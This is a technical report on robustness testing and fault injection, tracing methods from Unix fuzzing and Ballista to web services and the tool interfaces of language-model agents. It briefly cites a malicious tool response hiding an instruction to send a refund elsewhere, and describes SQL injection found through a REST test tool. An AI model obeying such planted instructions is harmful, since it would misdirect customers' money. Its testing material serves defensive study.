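# Robustness Testing and Fault Injection for the Tool Interfaces of Language Model Agents

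## How agents call tools, and what a robustness test asks

Robustness testing checks software by giving it bad inputs, or bad responses from the systems it depends on, and recording whether it handles them correctly. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) defines a component's robustness as the degree to which it functions correctly given exceptional inputs or a stressful environment. Many of these tests use fault injection, in which the tester deliberately introduces a fault and observes the response. Engineers developed these methods starting around 1990, first on operating systems and then on middleware, the software that connects programs across a network.

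Since 2025 researchers have applied the same methods to agents. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. A tool is a function or API (a programming interface to another system) that the agent can call, for instance to look up an order or send a refund. Tools sometimes fail, but Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* that the usual agent benchmarks assume they respond correctly and on time. Developers' own tests rarely cover such failures either. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that only about 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects target security, performance, resilience or similar requirements, and most of those concern security.

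### One tool call from start to finish

A language model cannot run tools itself. It can output a structured request, which an ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the loop. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. If the model calls a tool, it stops and returns the tool's name and a set of arguments. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which continues from there. The loop repeats until the model stops for a reason other than a tool call, usually because it has produced a final answer. The model never receives the tool's code, only its description and whatever the calls return.

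Take a customer-service agent for an online shop. One of its tools is `refund_order(order_id, amount, currency)`, and this is the definition the model reads:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund all or part of a paid order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount":   { "type": "number" },
      "currency": { "type": "string",
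                    "description": "Three-letter code, e.g. EUR" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "currency"]
  }
}
```

The schema specifies the names and types of the parameters. It cannot limit a refund to what the customer paid, because that amount varies by order and is stored in the shop's database, so only the tool's code can check the limit.

Suppose a customer reports that a 40-euro lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, and the model then writes arguments for the refund. The harness checks their types against the schema and sends this message (every real message also carries some version and capability fields):

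```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 40.00, "currency": "EUR" }
  }
}
```

The tool pays the money back and the server returns a result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [ { "type": "text",
                   "text": "Refunded 40.00 EUR for order A-1042." } ],
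    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The harness copies the text into the model's context, which is all the input the model has at that moment, and the model writes a reply telling the customer that the refund is on its way. The model had taken the order number in the refund call from an earlier tool result. If the lookup had returned another customer's order number, the refund call would have used that number, and the argument would still have been valid.

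### What MCP standardises

The two messages follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common client-server standard for offering tools to agents. MCP also lets applications share context with language models and build integrations that developers can combine (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The messages use JSON-RPC 2.0, an older convention for calling functions on another machine.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles. The host is the application that contains the model, and it does most of the work this report assigns to the harness. Each client runs inside the host and connects to exactly one server, which provides tools. Every request is self-contained, and the full conversation stays with the host. The server behind `refund_order` therefore receives three arguments but no information about the broken lamp, so it cannot detect that the customer asked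 for something else.

MCP does not determine how an agent plans or when it retries. Iannillo and colleagues connected three agent frameworks to the same MCP tools, and the frameworks differed in both.

The Model Context Protocol reports errors in two ways, which affect whether the model sees them. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) page separates protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool or a malformed request, from tool execution errors, such as an API failure or an amount out of range. An execution error arrives as a normal result with `isError` set to true and a plain-text explanation, which clients should pass to the model. Clients may also pass on protocol errors, but the protocol's developer documentation, *Errors*, describes a protocol error as one that the model never sees.

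The split affects whether the model sees why its call failed. An accepted change proposal, Model Context Protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*, describes a flight-booking tool that accepts only future dates, a rule its schema could not express. The code editor Cursor kept sending dates in 2024 and repeated the same rejected call three times, because the explanation reached the client but not the model. Under the revised rule, the model receives the explanation and can correct its call. Anthropic relies on the same mechanism. According to its *Handle tool calls*, Claude retries an invalid call two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user.

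### Faults, failures and the CRASH classes

Most of this field's vocabulary comes from dependability engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the cause, or presumed cause, of a failure. Faults and failures form chains because one component's failure is an external fault for the next component that depends on it. If a bug at the payment company makes `refund_order` time out, the timeout is a failure of the tool and an external fault for the agent. If the agent then assures the customer that the money has been sent, the agent has failed too. The paper defines robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. This fits the older definition and suits agents well, since they get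 nearly all their information about the world from outside.

Tool faults can be explicit or silent, and the difference matters a great deal for what follows. An explicit error comes with a sign that something went wrong, such as a status code or the message "payment provider unavailable". A silent fault produces a well-formed, plausible response with wrong content. For example, the injector in *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) suppressed a change to a reservation in a simulated airline while the tool still returned a success status. In the shop, the equivalent is "Refunded 40.00 EUR" when no money has moved. No schema check catches this, because the response matches the schema.

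A response that never comes fits neither description at first. It usually turns into an explicit error once the harness reaches its time limit and reports a timeout. (The literature is untidy here. Iannillo and colleagues call an endless hang a "silent drop", though the agent receives no false content from it.)

A tester needs an oracle, which is a procedure for deciding whether a run passed or failed. Even a very crude oracle is quite useful for testing operating systems. Kropp and colleagues used the specification "doesn't crash, doesn't hang", which a program can check without knowing what the tested function is for. But this oracle would pass an agent that gives a customer false information about a refund, as long as the agent didn't crash or hang.

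Crashes and hangs are also only part of what can go wrong in an operating system. In 1997 Koopman, Sung and colleagues, in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*, counted as a failure any wrong error or success code, any abnormal termination and any loss of program control. They sorted the failures by their effect on the user into five classes, whose initials spell CRASH:

- Catastrophic: the operating system crashes, or the failure affects several tasks.
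- Restart: a task or process hangs and needs a restart.
- Abort: a task or process aborts, for example after trying to use memory it has no right to.
- Silent: the call returns no error code when it should return one.
- Hindering: the call returns an incorrect error code.

The classes apply fairly easily to tools. If the refund server accepts an amount of -1 and reports success, the failure is Silent. If it reports "order not found" when only the currency code was wrong, the failure is Hindering, and it may well lead the model to look for a different order. A tool's Silent failure is also one way a silent fault can reach the agent.

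### Two directions of testing

There are two places to inject a fault into a tool call, and they test different things.

Malformed arguments test the tool and its server. The tester acts as the caller and sends `refund_order` a null order number, a negative amount or a currency code ten thousand characters long. A robust server rejects each with an accurate message and keeps running. Koopman and colleagues justified such tests for operating systems by noting that application software is seldom free of bugs, so invalid inputs will eventually arrive. The argument applies at least as well to language models, which sometimes omit a required parameter or send last year's date.

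A tester can test an agent by replacing the true response to a reasonable call with an error, a delay or a wrong value. This tests the model and the harness together, since the harness may act before the model reads anything. For example, suppose a refund goes through but the response is lost, and the harness is set to repeat any call that times out. The customer may then receive the refund twice, even though the model made no bad decisions.

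The MCP specification sets stricter rules for the server than for the agent. Servers *must* validate all tool inputs, but clients only *should* check structured results against the tool's output schema, and a tool need not have one. Avižienis and colleagues measure one system's "(perhaps unthinking or unwilling) trust" in another by the extent to which it fails to provide for the other's failures. An agent shows this trust in its tool when it repeats "refunded" to the customer without checking the order again.

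Both kinds of test imitate accidents. Iannillo and colleagues restrict their injected faults to common production problems, such as misconfiguration, brief outages, changed schemas and garbled output, and they exclude intelligent attackers. Security testing starts from malicious faults, which somebody introduces to do harm, such as a tool response with a hidden instruction to send the refund to another account. These faults differ from accidents in their cause, which the message alone may not reveal, since a wrong amount can come from a rounding bug or from a thief. Robustness testers choose faults that commonly occur, whereas security testers look for those that would do the most damage, so an agent that handles every accident in a test suite may still be easy to attack.

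### A caller that interprets

In classic software the caller is fixed code. A program that uses a refund service might contain a rule to wait two seconds after a "service unavailable" status and try again, at most three times. It follows this rule every time, and an engineer can read the rule in advance. Kropp and colleagues could count on such regularity in the components they tested. Their results were highly repeatable, and they could isolate a single failing test case and put it in a bug report.

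A model has no such rule unless the harness supplies one. It receives "payment provider unavailable" as text, alongside the customer's complaint and the shop's instructions, and chooses its next action. It may try again, check whether the refund went through, hand the case to a colleague, or promise the money for tomorrow. Several of these actions are acceptable, which is why Huo and colleagues describe correctness for agents in terms of distributions, whereas conventional software often has one expected output for each input. They also note that the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the system, so the developer may be unable to tell a real defect from random variation in sampling.

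He and colleagues measured part of this variation. In their airline example, two runs have the same suppressed reservation change, and in both the agent wrongly tells the customer that the flight has been changed. The agent read the unchanged reservation before saying this in one run, but only afterwards in the other. The study had usable repeat runs for 89 combinations of fault case and agent configuration. In 11 of these, the repeat runs differed in whether evidence against the false information reached the agent before it first used the affected fact, only afterwards, or not at all.

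A pass rate alone would hide such differences. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates outcome consistency from trajectory consistency. The first is whether an agent gets the same result, success or failure, on repeated attempts at a task, and the second is whether it takes similar steps to get there. If the refund agent apologizes sensibly after one timeout, that is weak evidence that it handles timeouts well. The tester has to inject the same fault several times, record both the agent's actions and the outcome of each run, and use an oracle that accepts more than one good response.

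## Testing operating systems with exceptional parameters

### Random characters and Unix utilities

In the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin began feeding random characters to the utility programs that come with Unix operating systems. The group published its first results in 1990. *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) summarises them as showing that simple random tests could crash or hang 25–33% of the utilities.

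The testing tool, fuzz, is little more than a generator of random characters. Its options restrict the output to printable characters or also allow control characters and the zero byte, and reusing a random seed reproduces the same output. A tester sends this output, say 100,000 characters, to a program such as `eqn`, which processes equations. The program fails if it crashes or loops forever. Because this oracle is so crude, the group could test more than eighty programs on nine systems in its 1995 study.

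Where the group had the source code, it traced each failure to a cause, and most causes were simple errors with pointers and arrays. In `ctags`, which builds a cross-reference of C programs, a loop copies characters from a file into an array until it reaches the end of the line or of the file. The loop never checks whether the array is full, so a long enough line overwrites the memory after it. A test suite could execute every line of that loop and still miss the problem, because the fault is a missing check. Philip Koopman, one of the originators of the CRASH classes, explains in a blog post, *Mutation Testing* (2016), that code coverage measures how much of the existing code the tests have run, whereas robustness testing often finds places where code for an exceptional situation is missing.

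Software suppliers were slow to fix these bugs. Miller's group had published its tools and results and taken them to the major Unix vendors, yet many of the 1990 bugs were still in the 1995 releases. Failure rates fell from 29 to 23% on SunOS and from 33 to 18% on HP-UX. The seven commercial systems in the 1995 study averaged 23%, against 9% for Linux and 6% for the free GNU utilities. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2020) repeated the basic tests three decades after the first ones and reported that 12% of the utilities failed on Linux, 16% on MacOS and 19% on FreeBSD. The selection of programs had changed, so the figures don't show a precise trend, but the tests were clearly still finding bugs.

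One experiment in the 1995 study tested how programs handle a failure returned by the system. The group simulated a computer with no memory left, so that a program's request for more memory failed. Almost half of the tested programs crashed because they did not check the response. This is an early example of a method testers now use on agents, replacing a tool's result with an error.

When the group began testing graphical programs, which receive their input as messages in a fixed format, completely random bytes mostly exercised the code that reads the format. A test value must pass the first check to reveal anything about the second. Miller and colleagues recall that they reached deeper into the programs and found more bugs as they made the messages more valid, with correct fields, mouse positions inside a real window, and a key release for every key press.

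### From random bytes to typed parameters

The same difficulty is worse for an operating-system function, which takes a fixed list of parameters, each with its own type. For example, `read()` copies data from an open file into memory. Its parameters are a file descriptor (the number a program uses to refer to an open file), a buffer (the memory that receives the data) and a length. A random integer hardly ever matches an open file, so nearly all random calls would test how `read()` handles a bad descriptor, and almost none would test how it handles the buffer.

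Ballista, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, used chosen values instead. It grew out of the 1997 benchmark by Koopman and colleagues, who logged the system calls made by a graduate student's everyday tools and wrote 2,059 tests for the seven most frequent. Kropp and colleagues extended the idea to 233 functions of POSIX, a standard that defines what Unix-like operating systems offer to programs, from file handling to mathematics. To test a function, Ballista needs only its name and the types of its parameters, not its source code or a description of what it does.

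For each data type, the programmers wrote a pool of test values based on their experience with software defects and with how compilers and operating systems behave. The integer pool contains 0, 1, -1, the largest and smallest integers, and numbers at or next to powers of two. The string pool includes a null pointer, an empty string, a 64-kilobyte string, and a string with a harmful formatting code.

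Some test values require setup, such as a descriptor for a file open for reading, which needs a file to exist. Ballista therefore attaches a small piece of code, a constructor, to every test value. For an integer, the constructor just returns the number. For a file descriptor, it may create a file, write data into it, set the permissions and open it. Another constructor opens a file and then deletes it, so that the descriptor refers to a deleted file. A single test can therefore reproduce a situation that a program would normally reach only after several calls. After the test, a matching destructor removes whatever the constructor made.

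Ballista then combines every value of each parameter with every value of the others. The pools hold 13 file descriptors, 15 buffers and 16 lengths, so `read()` gets 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests. In outline:

```text
for each of 13 file descriptors
  for each of 15 buffers
    for each of 16 lengths
      start a new process
      construct the three values
      call read(descriptor, buffer, length)
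      record whether the call returned, aborted or hung
      destroy the three values
```

Each test runs in its own process, so an abort in one test doesn't affect the next. The operating system reports whether the process ended abnormally, and a watchdog timer catches hangs. Detecting a crash of the whole machine requires a second computer. In the 1997 set-up, a watchdog on that computer received regular "I'm alive" messages from a small starter program on the test machine. The starter relaunched the benchmark process if only that process stopped. If the starter's messages stopped too, the watchdog recorded a system crash.

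The number of combinations multiplies with every added parameter, but most functions still needed fewer than 5,000 tests, which took less than a minute. For the seven functions that needed more, Ballista drew a pseudo-random sample of 5,000, and the failure rates were within one percentage point of those from exhaustive testing. The whole POSIX suite ran in about three hours on a workstation.

Writing the tests took little work because many functions share the same data types. Of the 233 functions, 71 take a string, 63 a buffer and 55 an integer, and 20 types cover all the functions. Kropp and colleagues wrote 190 test values for these types, each typically taking one to fifteen lines of code. The�values written for `read()` could be reused for `write()`, which has the same three parameter types.

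Reusing one pool of test values for every parameter of the same type saves work, but it misses values that are wrong only because of what the parameter means. A pool for numbers will contain 0 and -1 whatever the number stands for, so the tests would call the `refund_order` tool with a negative amount. They wouldn't try refunding 40.01 euros for a lamp that cost 40, because choosing that value requires knowing what a refund is.

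### Why the pools contain valid values

Kropp and colleagues included ordinary values in their robustness tests because a bad value that the function handles correctly can hide another that it would handle badly. This is called masking.

Their example is `write()`, which copies data from a buffer to a file. On several systems, a call with length zero returned normally whatever the other parameters were, presumably because the function had nothing to copy and never touched the buffer. With a valid length above zero and a null buffer, the function tried to read memory it wasn't allowed to access, and the process aborted. A test suite that used only suspicious lengths could have missed this failure.

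The order in which a function checks its parameters matters for the same reason. If `refund_order` rejects a null order number before it checks the amount, a call with a null order number and an amount of -1 tests only the first check. The tester also needs a call with a real, refundable order and an amount of -1. For a function with three parameters, the most informative tests will often have two good values and one bad one. Testing every combination of values includes these calls automatically, and it also finds failures that need a particular pair or triple of values. Kropp and colleagues report that in a number of cases the full combinations exposed failures that simpler searches over one or two parameters would have missed.

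### The normalised failure rate

A function with three parameters may have thousands of tests and a function with one parameter only ten, so a plain count of failures mostly reflects the functions with many parameters. Kropp and colleagues instead calculated the share of failed tests for each function and then took the mean over all functions. For *N* functions, where function *i* fails *f* of its *t* tests:

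$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f_i}{t_i}$$

Suppose one function fails 5 of 10 tests and another fails 30 of 3,000. Pooling the tests gives 35 failures in 3,010, or 1.2%, and the first function has little effect on the result. The normalised failure rate is the mean of the two functions' rates, 50% and 1%, which is 25.5%. It equals the chance of a failure if one picks a function at random and then one of its tests at random.

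The rate is based on the number of failed tests, not the number of bugs. Each buffer value in the `read()` suite occurs in 13 × 16 = 208 tests, so one missing check for a null buffer could produce up to 208 failures. Koopman and colleagues had already defended counting failures. They argued that someone choosing an operating system wants to know how many opportunities there are to run into a failure, and has little use for the number of underlying defects, which are hard to trace even with the source code. If one defect causes hundreds of failures, the vendor can fix it and get a much better score with the next release.

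The rate also does not predict how often a system fails in normal use. Null pointers are far more common in the test pools than in working programs, and the mean gives a rarely used function the same weight as `read()`. Weighting the functions by frequency of use would help with a particular application, but Kropp and colleagues thought applications varied too much for a general weighting. They recommend the rate mainly for comparing one system's whole set of functions with another's.

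### What the tests found

Kropp and colleagues ran about 730,000 tests on ten operating systems. For each system, the last column in this table shows the total number of failures they list divided by the total number of tests they ran.

| System | Functions tested | Functions without a failure | Normalised failure rate | Failed tests, all functions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIX 4.1 | 186 | 58% | 9.99% | 18.1% |
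| LynxOS 2.4.0 | 223 | 51% | 11.89% | 19.1% |
| Linux 2.0.18 | 190 | 55% | 12.54% | 18.6% |
| Irix 6.2 | 226 | 58% | 12.62% | 16.5% |
| HP-UX 10.20 | 186 | 49% | 13.05% | 19.5% |
| SunOS 5.5 | 233 | 55% | 14.55% | 16.6% |
| Digital Unix 4.0 | 233 | 47% | 15.07% | 19.8% |
| NetBSD 1.3 | 182 | 46% | 16.39% | 24.7% |
| FreeBSD 2.2.5 | 175 | 44% | 20.28% | 25.8% |
| QNX 4.24 | 206 | 37% | 22.69% | 30.6% |

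These were mature products, and even on the best of them more than 40% of the functions aborted or hung in at least one test. Almost all the failures were aborts. Some of the functions "without a failure" may also be faulty, since the tests detected only crashes, hangs and aborts.

The pooled share is higher than the normalised rate on every system, so the functions with the most tests also failed more often. The ranking also depends on the measure. AIX has the lowest normalised rate, but Irix and SunOS have lower pooled shares. QNX has the highest failure rate on both measures. A gap of one or two points between systems therefore means little, especially since the systems did not offer the same functions.

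Kropp and colleagues left the most serious failures, system crashes, out of the rates in both columns because a crash made it difficult to keep the recorded data. On three systems, a single function could crash the whole machine: `munmap` on Irix, `mmap` on HP-UX and `setpgid` on LynxOS. With these crashes left out, LynxOS has the second-lowest rate in the table, although an ordinary program could crash it with one call.

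A single test was nearly always enough to reproduce a failure. An older version of Digital Unix was an exception, where it seemed to take two or three successive tests to crash the system through `mq_receive`, a function for passing messages between programs. One call had probably damaged something inside the operating system, and a later call then triggered the crash. Ballista wasn't designed to look for such sequences.

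A larger study added the failures that leave no visible trace. Koopman and DeVale (2000), in *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*, tested up to 233 functions on each of 15 systems and sorted the outcomes of the tests with exceptional inputs. (How they recognised a missing error code belongs with the problem of the oracle, in the section on deciding whether an agent handled a fault correctly.) Depending on the system:

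- 55–76% of the tests produced an error code.
- 18–33% ended in the abnormal termination of the call.
- About 6–19% gave no sign of an error at all.

Another 1–3% revealed that a system had not implemented behaviour that the standard defines for unusual situations. Individual calls crashed five of the 15 systems. The most common sources of failure were illegal pointers, numeric overflows and reading past the end of a file. The percentages are not comparable with the 1998 rates, which also cover tests whose values were all valid. The silent failures, however, are a new finding. On the worst system, nearly one exceptional call in five gave the program no warning, and the 1998 tests would have passed all of those calls.

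Windows had a different set of functions, so Shelton, Koopman and Devale (2000), in *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API*, used Ballista to generate new tests for it. They ran more than two million tests on six versions of Windows, covering 237 functions and system calls, and ran similar tests on Linux. Very simple programs could crash Windows 95, Windows 98 and Windows CE. Windows NT, Windows 2000 and Linux never crashed, but how they compared depended on the kind of function, which a single score for each system would have hidden. Linux was much better at returning recoverable errors for calls to the operating system itself. Windows NT and 2000 did better than Linux with its usual library on functions of the C library, the standard routines that C programs use.

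Robustness scores can also miss other differences between systems. In *Benchmarking The Dependability of Windows NT4, 2000 and XP*, Kalakech, Kanoun and colleagues exposed the three systems to erroneous behaviour by applications and found their robustness similar. However, the systems' reaction and restart times differed noticeably, and restart time changed significantly when the application had hung or aborted.

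### Response regions and wrappers

A list of several hundred failed tests is hard to read, but failures often occur at neighboring input values. Koopman and colleagues plotted them on a map with one axis for each parameter. They used the term "response region" for a range of input values that produces the same class of failure.

Their first map shows `fstat()`, which looks up information about a file, on QNX. It plots 7 file handles against 9 buffers, for 63 tests in all. The failures occur only when the buffer is null or -1 and the handle refers to something open. (The map labels these failures as aborts, but the paper's text describes hangs.) Even without the source code, this pattern suggests that the function checks the handle but uses the buffer without checking it.

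The map for `write()` has three dimensions: the file handle, the buffer and the length. Some calls with a null or -1 buffer hung, and several other combinations failed silently. With a closed file, a deleted file, an altered handle or a handle of -1, the function never failed, whatever the buffer and length. This looks like masking again, since a bad handle probably ended the call before the bad buffer could cause a failure.

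Once someone knows which parameter values make a function fail, they can block those values without changing the operating system by using a wrapper, a small function that programs call in place of the original. For `fstat()` on QNX, the wrapper would check whether the buffer pointer is null or -1, return the proper error code if so, and otherwise pass the call on. A user could install the wrapper immediately and remove it when the vendor repairs the function.

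Writing wrappers by hand for hundreds of functions is tedious, and Fetzer and Xiao (2002), in *An automated approach to increasing the robustness of C libraries*, automated most of the work. Their system, HEALERS, reads each library function's parameter types from header files and manual pages, generates a fault injector for that function, and uses the results to work out a "robust" type for each argument. From these types, and optionally some manual editing, it builds a wrapper that checks the arguments before every call. In an evaluation with Ballista tests, the wrapper could prevent crashes, hangs and aborts, but silent failures are not listed among the failures it prevented. Such a wrapper can detect an invalid pointer, but it has no obvious way to detect that a valid pointer leads to the wrong data.

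### Whose bug is a bad parameter?

QNX, the system with the highest failure rate in 1998, had already produced many aborts in the 1997 tests. Koopman and colleagues asked its support staff about them and learned that the company's testing had not emphasised exceptional conditions and that it regarded such problems as bugs in the application. On this view, a program that passes a null buffer to `fstat()` is wrong, and the operating system need not handle the error.

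The testers conceded much of this. Koopman and colleagues call the company's position true "from a certain point of view", and Dizard (1998), in *DARPA project probes COTS software testing and hardening*, quotes Koopman as saying that Ballista's findings are "not necessarily bugs in the strict software engineering sense". For some functions the objection is quite convincing. On Digital Unix, `longjmp`, which makes a program continue from a different address, failed every one of its tests. The standard does not require it to survive a bad address, and it is hard to see how it could. A weak function may also do little harm if other parts of the system contain the damage, which tests of single functions don't measure.

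But Kropp and colleagues point out that most of the other functions could plausibly have returned an error code. The calling program can react to an error code, whereas an abort ends it. Blaming the caller also assumes that the caller could have known better. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course because software in its inertial guidance system failed while converting a number between formats. The backup system then failed in the same way, as Dizard recounts. The software came from Ariane 4, and its lack of robustness appeared only under the new rocket's different flight conditions. For agents' tools, MCP makes the server responsible for handling invalid inputs by requiring it to validate them.

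Koopman and colleagues reported that the vendor of FTX, an operating system for high-availability computers, carefully tested both normal and exceptional conditions. FTX was the only one of the five systems in their 1997 comparison that never hung, but it still had silent failures and did worse than QNX on those.

*Robust Software* (DeVale and Koopman, 2002) reports that developers mainly cite performance and practicality as reasons for leaving software fragile. DeVale and Koopman made three systems at least five times as robust, usually slowing them by less than 2% and nearly always by less than 5%. According to *Notes from E-commerce Dependability Workshop at DSN 2002* (Fox, 2002), their method checks a function's inputs before a bad value can corrupt anything important, and caches information about values to reduce the overhead of the checks. DeVale and Koopman also asked three professional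 development groups to estimate how robust their own software was. Two groups could do so to some extent, while the third group's estimates diverged more from the test results.

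## The same tests on middleware and web services

### What the network changes

Ballista's testers controlled the machine and could see each process abort or hang. A web service usually runs on someone else's server, so the tester sees only requests and replies.

The tester does get a published, machine-readable interface description, which lists the names and parameter types that Ballista needs. In CORBA, a middleware standard from the 1990s, this is an interface definition file. In SOAP, an older standard for web services, it is a WSDL document. Most current web services use REST, a looser style in which every resource has an address. A request combines that address with a verb such as GET or POST. REST doesn't require a description, but many providers publish one in the OpenAPI format. An agent's tool schema serves the same purpose.

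Serialisation, the conversion of arguments into text or bytes for transmission, adds new ways for a call to be wrong. A C compiler rejects a call with a missing argument, but a JSON message can simply leave one out. If a refund service has no valid currency to work with, the request may have arrived in any of these forms:

```json
{ "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 40.00, "currency": "" }
{ "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 40.00, "currency": null }
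{ "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 40.00 }
```

The server may handle each of them in different code, and any one of the three may crash it.

In principle, replies carry more information than the return of a system call. On the web, every reply has a status code: 200 to 299 means success, 400 to 499 means the request was wrong, and 500 or above means the server failed. But the tester has to trust that the code is correct. Agnelo (2020) also notes, in *A robustness testing approach for RESTful Web Services*, that an outside client cannot tell whether a restart would repair the server.

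### Exceptions and damaged messages in CORBA

CORBA lets a program call an object on another machine, even if the object is written in a different programming language. Software called an object request broker carries the call and the reply. If the call fails, the caller should receive an exception, a signal that its code can catch and handle. According to Oracle's developer documentation, the interface file defines some exceptions, and CORBA predefines others for problems in the network or inside the broker. Applications often cannot recover from the predefined exceptions.

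Pan, Koopman and colleagues (2001), in *Robustness Testing and Hardening of CORBA ORB Implementations*, adapted Ballista to the client side of these brokers and tested three C++ implementations on Solaris and Linux. A call passed if it returned successfully or raised a CORBA exception. It failed if it crashed the computer, hung or aborted a thread, raised an unknown exception, falsely reported success or gave misleading error information. Counting an unknown exception as a failure makes sense because a programmer can prepare only for exceptions that the standard or the interface file lists. Agnelo, whose dissertation reviews the earlier research, reports that the tests revealed significant weaknesses.

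Fernsler and Koopman made a similar distinction in 1999, when they applied Ballista to the software that connects simulators under the High Level Architecture standard. The software's designers intended it to handle every exception, but according to Agnelo's review, one version failed 6% of the tests and two others failed 10%.

Both studies passed bad values through an intact interface. Marsden, Fabre and Arlat (2002), in *Dependability of CORBA systems*, instead injected faults into the communication. They targeted requests to two standard services on several off-the-shelf CORBA products: the naming service, which finds objects by name, and the event service, which distributes notifications. A network can corrupt, lose, duplicate or reorder messages even when the caller makes no mistake. For a refund request, duplication is the dangerous fault because the second message is as valid as the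 first.

Marsden and colleagues observed crashes, hangs and application exceptions in both services, but the results suggested that the faults had mainly stressed the broker rather than the services behind it. Miller's group had run into the same problem with graphical programs. To test the naming service itself, the tester needs a message that the broker can read but that contains a value the service should reject.

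### Java messaging and SOAP services

A group at the University of Coimbra in Portugal also built its tests this way for messaging middleware and web services. *Advancing Software Services Robustness* (Laranjeiro, 2012) sets out a general procedure that combines valid and invalid parameters, and demonstrates it on both.

The messaging tests target the Java Message Service, through which a program sends a message to a provider that stores it until the receiver collects it. The delay matters for testing, because the provider may accept a bad message without complaint and the damage may appear later, somewhere else. Agnelo describes the procedure:

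1. Send valid messages and record normal behaviour.
2. Change fields of further messages just before they leave the sender, using null, empty and extreme values.
3. Send valid messages again and look for problems that the second phase left behind.

The third phase could catch a failure like the delayed crash on Digital Unix. The tests found only a few robustness problems, but some were severe because someone could deny service to everyone else by sending a malformed message.

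For SOAP services, the group derived its test values from the parameter types in the WSDL document, much as Ballista used pools. Tigulla and Vieira (2026) summarise the rules in *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications*. The rules replace text with null, empty, unprintable or overlong values, and numbers with null, zero, negative or extreme ones. They also remove or repeat list elements and delete whole fields from the message. The group implemented this method in an online tool, wsrbench, which Laranjeiro, Pereira and colleagues describe as generating wrong data for the parameters of a service's operations.

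The Coimbra researchers also worked on repairs. A WSDL document may declare an amount as a number without specifying which amounts are acceptable. Laranjeiro proposes that providers publish the complete domain of every input and output. A program can then generate a wrapper that checks each request against these domains and blocks invalid requests before the service runs. HEALERS, the system for C libraries, had to discover safe argument types by experiment, whereas here the developer states them.

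Laranjeiro, Vieira and Madeira (2014), in *A Technique for Deploying Robust Web Services*, combined testing and repair in one automated process, in which robustness tests find problems and input checks then mitigate them. The checks can cover dependencies between parameters. In the refund example, an amount of 40.50 is valid in euros but not in yen, which has no smaller unit in use. The researchers applied the process to three implementations of TPC-App, a benchmark that simulates an online shop, and to several public services, and reported that it made them more robust.

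A malicious request can lie within the declared domain. For these cases Laranjeiro adds a learning phase, in which the wrapper builds a profile of normal requests. The wrapper then rejects requests outside that profile. Some legitimate requests will also be new, so it needs heuristics for handling unfamiliar requests.

### REST services and bBOXRT

Agnelo found no earlier method for testing the robustness of REST services and built one, a tool called bBOXRT. It reads a service's OpenAPI description, generates random requests that comply with it and sends them. It then creates faulty requests by changing one parameter at a time in only the requests that succeeded, which reduces masking.

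The tool has 49 rules for changing a parameter:

| Parameter type | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | 2 | empty value, null |
| List | 4 | remove every element, duplicate random elements |
| True or false | 2 | reverse the value |
| Number | 15 | -1, largest value of the type plus 1, declared minimum minus 1 |
| Text | 7 | add unprintable characters, append a database command |
| Bytes | 2 | swap pairs of elements |
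| Date | 9 | 29 February 1985, 100 years earlier |
| Date and time | 8 | 25:58:04, 24 hours later |

The rules for dates also apply to parameters that combine a date and a time. Some rules, unlike Ballista's pools, use the range that the description declares for a particular parameter.

Agnelo ran the tool on 52 services with 1,351 testable operations. Forty of the services came from a public directory. The others were six popular commercial services, the interface for managing Docker containers, a telephone company's business service and four small services written for research. At least one robustness problem appeared in 26 services and in 167 operations, about 12% of the operations tested. The problems involved 525 of 7,167 parameters.

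Some commercially important services failed the tests, though Google Calendar, Trello and Giphy showed no failures. Google Drive returned status 500 and an error with a null message when a random string replaced a page token. Three Spotify operations returned a general server error for inputs such as an empty parameter.

After removing repeats, Agnelo counted 24,372 combinations of a fault and a parameter that caused a failure. About 97% were Abort failures, here meaning an unexpected exception or error, the other 608 were Hindering, and none were Silent. The absence of Silent failures is surprising given how many occurred on POSIX systems, and the oracle is probably the reason. A quick search of the 399,901 test responses picked out 68,372 with obvious or suspicious signs, such as a stack trace (a list of the functions running when a program failed). Agnelo "optimistically" treated the rest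 as correct, so a service that accepted an impossible value and returned a normal-looking success message would usually have passed.

Random requests that were meant to be valid also triggered 146 failures. In 81 of these, the generator had happened to produce one of the faults in the table. Agnelo couldn't explain the other 65 and left them out of the analysis.

Some robustness failures turned out to be security flaws. BikeWise, a public service about bicycle incidents, has a `limit` parameter for the number of results. When bBOXRT sent a negative value, the server inserted it into a database query without checking it, and the error message contained the whole query and the name of the database product. Agnelo then added an extra database command to a string in the same parameter, and the service accepted it. This is SQL injection, which can let an outsider read or change data. An identifier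 just outside the 32-bit range revealed the same weakness in a second operation. bBOXRT also has 801 ready-made attack strings for finding such flaws, but ordinary invalid numbers revealed both of these.

### Tests written by language models

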